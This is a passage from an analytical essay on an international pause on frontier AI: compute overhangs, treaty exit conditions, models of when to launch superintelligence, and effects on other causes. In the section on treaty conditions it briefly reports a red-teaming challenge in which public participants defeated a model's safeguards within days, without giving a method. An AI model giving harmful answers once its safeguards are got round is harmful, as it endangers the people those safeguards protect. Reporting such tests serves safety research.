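There is better evidence that algorithms would improve more slowly. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training only about 8 times as efficient at this scale, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

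Much of the difference seems to come from scale. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350, but that is a long extrapolation because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights.

Developers under a compute cap might fail to recognise the value of ideas like the Transformer, because a method that works very well in large training runs can look unremarkable in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that legal limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

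However, this could make the end of the cap more abrupt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training, an AI's capability is A × T when A is smaller than T, and T² otherwise.

Suppose that A and T both start at 1 and that research raises A to 10 while a cap keeps T at 1. In the extreme example, capability stays at 1 throughout the cap, then jumps to 100 if T rises to 10. If capability were always A × T, it would rise to 10 under the cap, and lifting the cap would add only a tenfold jump. The cap therefore limits capability more in the extreme example while it lasts, but is more dangerous to lift. This assumes that researchers can find the better algorithms without large experiments.

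*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another reason why past discoveries worked best at large scale. Developers expected their training runs to keep growing, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, so the slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues expect might be temporary.

### What happened to other technologies

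If overhangs were common, other technologies should have caught up quickly after an interruption. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but never quite returned to its old trend and soon stalled again. Few people were trying to break the record, so this is a weak parallel to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

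The US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 is another possible test. Industry became more efficient in those years, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that prices fell suddenly. Supporters of nuclear power do not expect a big jump either. They hope that lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s, but reactors would have to become about a million times cheaper to catch up with the trend of the mid-1960s.

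AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists paused experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Investors and skilled staff also leave a field during a ban, and the staff are especially slow to return.

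A reader of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed the American navy as a counterexample. The United States built few large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty, then expanded its fleet several-fold during the Second World War, with much better aircraft on its carriers. The author checked and found the data on fleet sizes too unreliable to use. Another reader added that the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan with or without the treaty.

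AI may also differ from most of these technologies. One reader of AI Impacts argued that progress in other fields usually depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is currently little or no overhang, because developers have been making breakthroughs at the limit of what available chips allow. An overhang would therefore have to build up during the pause.

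The search is fairly good evidence that an industry does not recover immediately when a government relaxes its own rules. It is weaker evidence about the collapse of a treaty between rivals, because a government that sees its rival racing again has a strong reason to drop all its rules, while one that relaxes a domestic ban can keep some of them.

### Leaving fewer chips behind

An agreement could reduce the overhang by limiting how many chips companies make. If the stock and quality of chips stayed constant and the research limits worked, the ten-year gain in the example would be 2.6-fold instead of 36-fold.

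One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement, who had helped publish the scenario, prefers this approach to Plan A. The commenter would let algorithms improve but slow their progress by heavily restricting computing power, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

That estimate depends on an early start. In the AI Futures Project's model, under one set of assumptions, AI takes over all coding at an AI company in 2030. If computing power stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year, because companies already have most of the chips they need.

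Under Plan A, companies would keep adding chips. Mutually assured compute destruction would remove most of the chip overhang if a government were willing to order it. But the factories would remain, and they could soon replace the destroyed chips with better ones than existed when the agreement was signed.

Governments could also get rid of the chips and factories at the start, as one reader of Plan A proposed. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) argues that this would be practical because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Governments would compensate the companies and pay generously for any unregistered chips handed in. They would also monitor former industry workers in case somebody tried to rebuild the supply chain in secret.

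The post argues that consumers would lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. That seems optimistic, because the most advanced factories also make chips for those devices. One reader asked whether TSMC would have to close altogether, but the post does not settle this.

Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild after such a dismantling, which would give others much more time to intervene. They left dismantling out of MIRI's draft treaty to preserve the use of existing AI and make the treaty easier to accept, and they hope good verification will be enough.

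| Approach | What a country has when the agreement fails | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit chip production | Roughly the chips it had at the signing | AI services expand slowly |
| Destroy new chips if the deal fails | The chips it had at the signing, plus working factories | A government has to order the destruction |
| Dismantle chips and factories | Only chips that somebody hid | Everyone loses most advanced AI |

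None of these would undo progress in algorithms. If limits on research had failed for ten years, a small hidden stock of chips would be enough for a dangerous training run, and dismantling the industry would mostly harm the countries that had complied.

### Writing the end into the agreement

Governments could also try to avoid a sudden end by agreeing in advance on how to raise the limits. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which must be met before a limit is raised, from termination conditions, which must be met before the whole agreement ends. None of the treaties he surveyed specifies what must be achieved before it can end. They mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

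Finke would judge a condition for relaxing the cap mainly by how accurately it shows whether AI has become safe enough. The condition should also leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and, ideally, have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | National control | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term runs out | Low | Medium | High |
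| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| Experts find enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High |

A fixed term is simple and has many precedents, but the cap would expire whether or not AI was safe by then. Companies would also know when to prepare for a race and lobby their governments against renewal.

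Expert judgement would be more accurate, but governments would first have to agree on what to ask the experts. They could ask a council of experts to estimate the risk of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But some governments might worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or be more willing to take risks than the council, and they would not want the council to overrule them.

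Alternatively, they could give the council a list of specific problems that researchers would have to solve, such as building a capable model that nobody can trick into giving dangerous answers. Even a specific list would need careful wording. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

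Scher and colleagues would ask for more before lifting MIRI's halt. Their possible conditions include alignment researchers with a record of success over many years, expert agreement that their methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under international monitoring. These conditions could easily take decades to meet. A country that wanted to keep the halt could also block the last condition by refusing to join the project.

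Lifting the cap after a period without incidents would be easier to check, but existing AI could be harmless even if the next generation would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

### Five years, then two more

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with relaxation conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

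This follows the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose members promised to study the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. But AI is developing too fast for governments to study it first, so Finke would impose limits immediately and postpone only the decision on how to lift them.

A short term keeps the overhang small. At the rates used above, the gain after five years would be 6-fold if research limits held and 900-fold if they failed. After seven years it would be 12-fold or 14,000-fold. But with a short term, a government eager to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the agreement. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase without the rest, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on being in that group.

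Members could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice at once could resume training before the outside country was ready. Almost three quarters of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

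Members would also get only those four months of warning if one of them left to race. In Gan's main example, an agreement is workable only if a country has almost seven months to respond. MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. A longer notice period protects members better from each other but less well from outsiders. If every country with a chance of building frontier AI had joined, the longer period would be clearly better. In that case, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

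Even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties sometimes allows a country to leave when circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks that a newcomer close to overtaking the members might count as such a change.

### A planned exit and a collapse

In a planned exit, the parties could raise the limit fourfold each year, measured in equivalent FLOP. That would be much slower than the 12-fold yearly pace before the pause, and this partly answers Belrose's objection to phasing a pause out. Researchers could test each generation of models before companies trained the next, and the parties could stop raising the limit if something went wrong.

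Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. In the example with working research limits, the parties would need about three and a half years to use up the overhang from a ten-year pause and about ten years for a thirty-year pause. If research limits had failed, what companies could train would grow 3.9-fold a year, almost as fast as the limit, so the parties would have to enforce limits more or less indefinitely to prevent a jump.

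A collapse would leave no time for such steps. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if Plan A broke down. In its scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year when the agreement was signed would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

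These figures are rough. If each tenfold increase made the explosion only 3.5 times as fast, the low end of AI Futures Project's range, it would take about a month in 2033 and two or three days in 2040. Even these times may be too short, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many chips a company has. But a restart that took several months would still be much faster than a planned exit.

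Ten years after the signing, most of the engineers who had trained frontier models could return to work. After thirty years, many would have retired and few younger people would have learned from them. A shortage of skilled people would slow the restart considerably after most bans, but it would matter less here because the companies would still have AI models from before the pause that can write most of the code.

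Safety researchers would also have had ten or thirty years to work on alignment. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that this direct benefit should outweigh a possible jump at the end, unless there is good reason to expect the jump to be very fast. This is persuasive for a planned exit, in which developers would have time to use what the researchers had learned. If the cap collapsed instead, companies and governments might fear that stopping to apply the new safety methods would let rivals overtake them.

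## Deaths, growth and other dangers during the years of waiting

Safety research might make AI much less dangerous during a pause of ten or thirty years, but waiting also has downsides. About 60 million people die each year, and superintelligence might save some of them if it arrived sooner and went well. People would also stay poorer than they could have been, and each year would bring some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI enough to outweigh these downsides.

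### How yearly risks add up

If a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent becomes about 5 per cent over ten years and 14 per cent over thirty.

Forecasters give lower figures for the worst events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 4 per cent. For engineered pathogens, the figures were 3 and 0.8 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the chance of a catastrophe on this scale during a thirty-year pause is 0.3 to 1.2 per cent from engineered pathogens and 1.6 to 3.2 per cent from nuclear weapons,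 though smaller nuclear wars are more likely.

An existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future for good, is less likely still. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of one from causes other than AI at about 6 per cent over a century. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, rounds this up to 10 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent a year. That adds up to 3 per cent over thirty years. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

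Any of these rates could change. Carlsmith thinks AI may put biological weapons within more people's reach faster than defences improve. A pause would not remove models that can already help with this, so he sees this risk as a reason to pause early, if at all. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a badly run pause might cause a recession in which people fight harder over limited resources, or that an exemption for national security might push AI work into the military.

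### Bostrom's patient

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, asks in the same paper when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient anyway.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as

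(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. It could be as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Governments could also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining AI risk each year, and the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

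Here p₀ is the AI risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. At that point AI would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
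|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, many people die while AI becomes hardly any safer.

These waits depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith considers Bostrom's figure much too high. Using 0.75 per cent in the same formula lengthens the best wait in the example from 9.4 to about 20 years and lowers the risk at launch to 6 per cent. The right answer is probably in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

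The best wait also depends on how much people value the distant future. Suppose the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its level each year. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait grows from 14 to 76 years, because centuries of extra life count for much less. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best wait falls to 27 years.

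Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. When the model includes this assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Plan A's pause, which begins once AI matches top human experts, fits this advice much better than a halt in 2027 would.

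The old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others to want an earlier launch of transformative AI. The old and the sick may not live to see the benefits, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. An effective treatment for ageing would make everyone more patient. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them no more than a wait of less than ten years does now.

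Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. One argued that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. Another pointed out that failed alignment might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complex position. That seems a fair way to use the model. It shows how much existing people could lose by waiting, but a government that also cares about future generations needs a different calculation.

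### How much danger economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk against higher living standards instead of longer lives. He asks how long people should keep using a hypothetical AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent for each year of use but also carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid risks, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as this ratio is lower than

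growth from AI ÷ extinction risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

At first it is, since the ratio is six, which is less than ten. But the ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them while death still takes everything they have. They should stop when the ratio reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how quickly an extra dollar matters less as people get richer.

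| How extra money loses value | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the limit drops from ten to five, and people should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the important result is how much the answer depends on them.

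When γ is 2 or more, money can improve life only up to a limit. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, a year of life today is worth 6 and a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. On those figures, people should not accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. If that wealth came a year later, each person would lose the equivalent of at most a sixth of a year, or two months, of life at today's standard of living.

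Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI greatly reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer in the way that extra money does. The case against a long pause therefore depends much more on medicine than on income, at least in rich countries. People in poor countries gain more from each extra dollar, so they could reasonably accept more risk for growth.

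Jones's simple model leaves out safety research, so waiting does not make AI safer in the model. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that a pause is best under some assumptions. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find cases in which people would rather not develop transformative AI at all.

### Whether standing still is safe

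*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that stopping progress is risky because the world already has dangerous technologies, whereas Jones treats stopping as safe. In the paper's first model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If progress stopped for good, the risk would never fall to zero, so a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Humanity can survive in the long run only if technology eventually makes the world much safer, and in that case faster progress shortens the dangerous period.

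For example, suppose the world has to get through fifty years of progress, with a 0.1 per cent risk each year, before it becomes safe. The total risk is 4.9 per cent. At half the speed, the same progress takes a hundred years and the total risk is 9.5 per cent.

Their second model suggests that risk might rise and then fall, because people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version, arguing that technology, rather than consumption, probably drives the worst risks. The 2024 version assumes that new technology always adds danger unless governments act, but finds that governments may still spend enough on safety to make survival possible. In a 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

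This is a stronger argument against permanent stagnation than against a pause in AI. The result holds when all technologies speed up or slow down together, whereas a pause in AI would let vaccines and other protective technologies continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that favouring such technologies may reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down everything. They also distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing it. If developing each new technology is like playing a round of Russian roulette, doing it sooner does not change the odds. A pause could improve them if researchers used it to make AI safer.

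At 0.1 per cent a year, even a ten-year freeze on all technology would add only about one percentage point of existential risk. If the danger from AI is large at the start, ten years of safety research could easily reduce it by more than that.

### When to stop waiting

All of this leads to a simple rule. Let R be the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if developers launched it now, and f the amount by which another year of work would reduce R. Let c be the yearly cost of waiting, expressed as an equivalent chance of extinction. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

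f > c × (1 − R)

The rule includes the last factor because a delay loses the benefits of AI only if the launch would have succeeded. When R is small, the rule reduces to comparing the yearly fall in AI risk with the yearly loss from waiting.

For someone who cares only about the survival of humanity, c is the risk of other existential catastrophes, about 0.1 percentage points a year. For someone who cares about the people now alive, deaths add as much as 0.75 points, if superintelligence could prevent them all. Slower growth is a smaller loss, because two months out of a remaining life of 40 years is about 0.4 per cent. Adding this to the full 0.75 points for deaths would be wrong, because two months hardly matter to people who could live for 1,400 years.

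The table shows the best wait if AI risk starts at 50 per cent. The calculations use the rule above and are not from any of the papers.

| Yearly cost of waiting | AI risk falls by 1% of its level a year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points: only humanity's survival counts | 170 years | 38 years | 8 years |
| 0.85 points: deaths count as well | 9 years | 18 years | 5 years |
| 2.5 points: Bostrom's death rate | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |

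The value given to future people matters most when research is slow. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argued that, from the standpoint of all future generations, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A civilisation that could last for billions of years loses almost nothing by starting its best period a little later, compared with what it would lose by dying out.

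Even then, other existential risks limit the wait. If they came to 0.5 percentage points a year instead of 0.1, the 38-year wait in the table would fall to about 23 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the 0.1 figure and assumes that AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year. On those numbers, humanity should launch AI once its risk is down to about 1 per cent. Binder adds that a government afraid for its own survival, for example under threat of nuclear war, would accept a higher AI risk than is best for humanity. Safety research could then backfire by making AI just safe enough for such a government to launch.

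The rule also counts against demanding near-certainty before lifting a pause. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a pause for a 1 per cent risk, or until someone has a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk is falling. If the risk is 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, another year of waiting removes only 0.1 percentage points, about as much risk as other dangers add. MIRI's conditions for ending its halt, such as expert agreement that alignment methods work on superintelligence, might therefore keep it in place too long. Bostrom fears that an international ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because each new group of leaders might prefer to wait a little longer.

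Carlsmith thinks that with ideal coordination, a delay of at least a few years would be worthwhile, and possibly a much longer one. Each year of delay would have to cut AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he considers quite easy for some years but perhaps not for decades. He is more doubtful about a pause in the real world. He worries that enforcing one could concentrate power in dangerous ways or let authoritarian countries catch up, and these harms are hard to express as a yearly rate. He also expects decades-long pauses to fail because governments cannot easily restrict research on algorithms. He still wants governments to be able to slow AI down if safety requires it.

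How fast safety research reduces the danger is the least certain number in these calculations, and the form of the pause affects it. A strict halt gives researchers few new models to study. If that slowed the yearly fall in risk from 10 to 1 per cent, the table's best wait for people now alive would drop from 18 years to 9, and AI would still be extremely dangerous when the wait ended. For somebody who cares only about humanity's survival, the best wait would instead grow from 38 years to 170, far longer than any nuclear arms control treaty has lasted.

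### What existing AI would still provide

Estimates of what is lost in each year of waiting should count only the benefits that the forbidden AI alone could provide. During a pause, hospitals, schools and companies could keep finding new uses for existing models. MIRI's draft treaty might also allow larger training runs for specialised medical AI. Carlsmith thinks that AI limited to particular tasks, or unable to pursue goals of its own, could in principle provide many of the benefits of more dangerous systems, though he expects this approach to sacrifice more of those benefits than its supporters hope.

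If permitted AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would, people now alive would lose about 0.48 points for each year of waiting instead of 0.85, and the best wait in the middle of the table would grow from 18 to 23 years. Half is probably too optimistic for the first decade. Bostrom expects even AI close to human level to reduce death rates only slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Most deaths today are from diseases linked to ageing, and nobody knows whether specialised AI could do much about ageing itself. Slow trials would also delay the benefits of superintelligence, so a one-year pause would cause fewer than 60 million extra deaths.

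Lost income depends more on the type of agreement. Plan A would let the economy grow extremely fast for years before superintelligence, so its delay would reduce growth very little. Under a strict halt, growth would have to come from existing models and ordinary progress. People in rich countries could probably bear that for a decade or two. The loss would be much greater for people who are poor today, unless the governments that imposed the halt found other ways to raise their incomes.

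## What strong global coordination would mean for other causes

A pause could change which problems deserve the most money from donors and governments, because AI would stay weaker for longer and governments would have just cooperated on something very difficult.

Many donors compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness, a method popular in effective altruism. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do, tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve, and neglectedness is how little other people spend on it. Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, the world spends $100 million on it, and 1 per cent more spending would solve 0.1 per cent of it. An extra $1 million would then save 1,000 lives. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same $1 million would save only 100.

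*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, an article by Rethink Priorities, argues that donors should judge projects one at a time instead of dropping whole causes because AI is coming. Its criteria are what a project needs to succeed, whether AI is good at those things, whether opponents will use AI too, and how soon the project produces results. Most articles of this kind compare AI that arrives soon with AI that arrives late and don't discuss a pause, so applying them to one takes some guesswork.

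### Better cooperation or a single deal

Governments might achieve a pause because they have become better at cooperating in general, in which case agreements on nuclear weapons and pandemics would probably become easier to reach too. But they might instead agree to a pause because an accident had frightened them, and then have little political capital left for anything else.

A pause alone would be fairly weak evidence of general cooperation. Scher and colleagues designed MIRI's treaty for governments that do not trust each other. Only a few firms control the supply of chips, and *An easy coordination problem* asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all warn of the danger, could not agree to stop. If so few people can bring about a pause, it would be little evidence that countries could agree on a climate treaty, which has to change how billions of people travel and heat their homes.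 A pause that had survived ten years of inspections would be better evidence than a newly signed one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the explanation matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments are good at cooperating. A new nuclear treaty has a 50 per cent chance of success if they are, and a 10 per cent chance if they are not. A campaign for the treaty raises its odds of success by a fifth, which adds 4.5 percentage points to a 50 per cent chance but only 1.8 points to a 10 per cent chance.

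Now suppose governments agree to a pause. If governments that are good at cooperating would do so 30 per cent of the time and others 5 per cent of the time, the chance that they are good at it rises to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

If fear would have produced the deal either way, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Suppose the effort spent on the deal also halves the nuclear treaty's chances.

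| | Before the pause | After it, if it reflects general cooperation | After it, if it was a single deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments are good at cooperating | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the nuclear treaty | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| What the campaign adds | 2.3 points | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |

The same campaign becomes about 50 per cent more valuable in one case and loses more than a third of its value in the other. Very good cooperation would also reduce its value. If the treaty already had a 90 per cent chance, the campaign would add only 1.5 percentage points, because governments would probably sign anyway.

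An agreement that governments reach out of fear can lead to further agreements. The Cuban missile crisis led to a partial test ban, and within ten years to the NPT and the ABM Treaty. Members of the ozone treaty later used its institutions to limit greenhouse gases. But the Soviet Union built germ weapons while it was negotiating over nuclear ones, and Western governments kept quiet about them partly to protect other arms agreements. Governments that depended on an AI treaty for their survival might similarly overlook a partner's misconduct on pandemics or human rights.

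### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate under a strict halt

Under a strict halt, people would keep today's AI and the economy would grow at an ordinary rate. The yearly risk of nuclear war would continue for longer, which would make lasting safety measures more valuable. If superintelligence would otherwise have transformed the nuclear danger in five years, a new hotline between two capitals might be useful for only five years. A 20-year halt could make it useful for four times as long.

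The halt would also remove one source of nuclear danger. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine deterrence and encourage first strikes. But the treaty they propose allows attacks on data centres as a last resort, so governments would need good ways to keep a dispute over AI from becoming a nuclear crisis. A pause agreed by the United States and China would also be little evidence that Russia would cooperate on nuclear risk. Russia and the United States together have more than four fifths of the world's nuclear warheads.

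Pandemic prevention would probably gain the most from work on physical defences. Rethink Priorities gives the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons. This does limited good while most would-be attackers don't know how to make such weapons, but becomes much more useful if AI supplies that knowledge. A halt would also delay better AI that might help defenders, and *How do AI timelines affect existential risk?* warns that delaying superintelligence could increase the danger from synthetic biology.

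International cooperation on pandemics is harder than on AI chips in one respect, because an outbreak can start in any country and thousands of laboratories handle dangerous germs. A pause would therefore help pandemic work mainly if it came from a general improvement in cooperation. Rethink Priorities points out that disease surveillance and the international arrangements around it could also be useful in an AI crisis. One reader of its article reported that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically, which would make pandemic work more neglected.

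A halt would weaken a common reason to delay spending on climate change. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) suggests that donors should move from reversible to irreversible problems because, with AI, a problem that costs $10 billion to fix today might cost only $5 billion in ten years. Without better AI, it might still cost close to $10 billion, and donors to clean-energy research would have less reason to expect AI to overtake their work. Waiting was already risky because much of the damage from carbon dioxide is irreversible on human timescales.

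The United States and China emit roughly two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so the habit of working together on AI could help a great deal with climate change. But cutting emissions means replacing power stations, cars and factories in almost every country, and governments willing to stop training AI models might still refuse to do that.

### Poverty, farmed animals and institutions under a strict halt

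Some donors give to global health now because they expect AI soon. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) argues that by 2040 a donor will either be dead or find few people who still badly need help. A halt would reverse this argument, since most people who are poor today would still be poor in ten years. Slow projects, such as building health systems and developing new vaccines, would have time to produce results.

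AI cannot fix every health problem, since better drugs would not help people who lose access to treatment. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that 14 million people could die between 2025 and 2030 because American political changes cut off the money and infrastructure for treatments that already exist.

A halt could also reduce philanthropic funding. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* reports an estimate that AI wealth may soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. Much of that wealth is in shares of AI companies, which would probably lose value if the companies could not train better models. Global health would then be more neglected, so each remaining dollar would do more good, but the total good done would fall.

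Work for farmed animals would keep its value for longer. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, doubt that in a radically transformed economy McDonald's would honour a promise to buy cage-free eggs. An earlier estimate of the value of such promises assumed that half would still matter after 37 years. Lizka and West apply a rough discount for AI, which shortens this to nine years. A pause would move the figure back towards 37.

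International cooperation would matter less for farmed animals than for the other causes, since most victories for farmed animals come from national laws or individual companies. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026) nevertheless lists traditional animal advocacy and efforts to widen people's moral concern among the work that benefits if superintelligence arrives late, because both take a long time.

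Institution building also becomes more valuable, for the same reason. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of supporting politicians in junior offices, who need years to reach influential ones. A halt would also need inspectors, and courts that could prevent officials from abusing their new powers. If the halt came from a single deal made out of fear, building such institutions might be the best way to make it more durable.

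### AI safety work during a halt

A halt would give AI safety researchers more time but fewer new models to study. It would probably favour theoretical research and the training of new researchers over urgent fixes for the next model. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If AI safety resources grew at that rate for 20 years, they would increase 7- to 87-fold, though the upper figure seems very unlikely. Early contributions that helped this growth would matter much more than a single extra researcher in year 20.

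Donors disagree about whether work does more good if AI arrives early or late. Forethought thinks that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most effect if fully automated AI research is 2 to 10 years away, while efforts to improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, have the most effect if it is more than 10 years away. *Timelines to what?* instead gives work three times as much weight if AI arrives before 2029 as if it arrives between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. These weights are based partly on a survey about a slightly different question.

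Part of Forethought's argument does not apply to a pause. Forethought expects AI to improve more gradually if it arrives late, because a late arrival probably means that AI has been hard to improve. A delay caused by governments would not be evidence of that, and chips that accumulated during the pause could make progress faster afterward. The most effective work might then be planning for the end of the pause, including a sudden end.

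### How a rising ceiling changes the comparison

Under Plan A, AI would keep improving until it matched top human experts, and the economy would roughly double every year. The next table compares both kinds of pause with no agreement. The ratings are judgements, not published estimates.

| Cause | Strict halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | More valuable | More valuable, especially early on |
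| Pandemics | More valuable | More valuable until AI can build better defences |
| Climate | More valuable | Less for new technology, more for rules on emissions |
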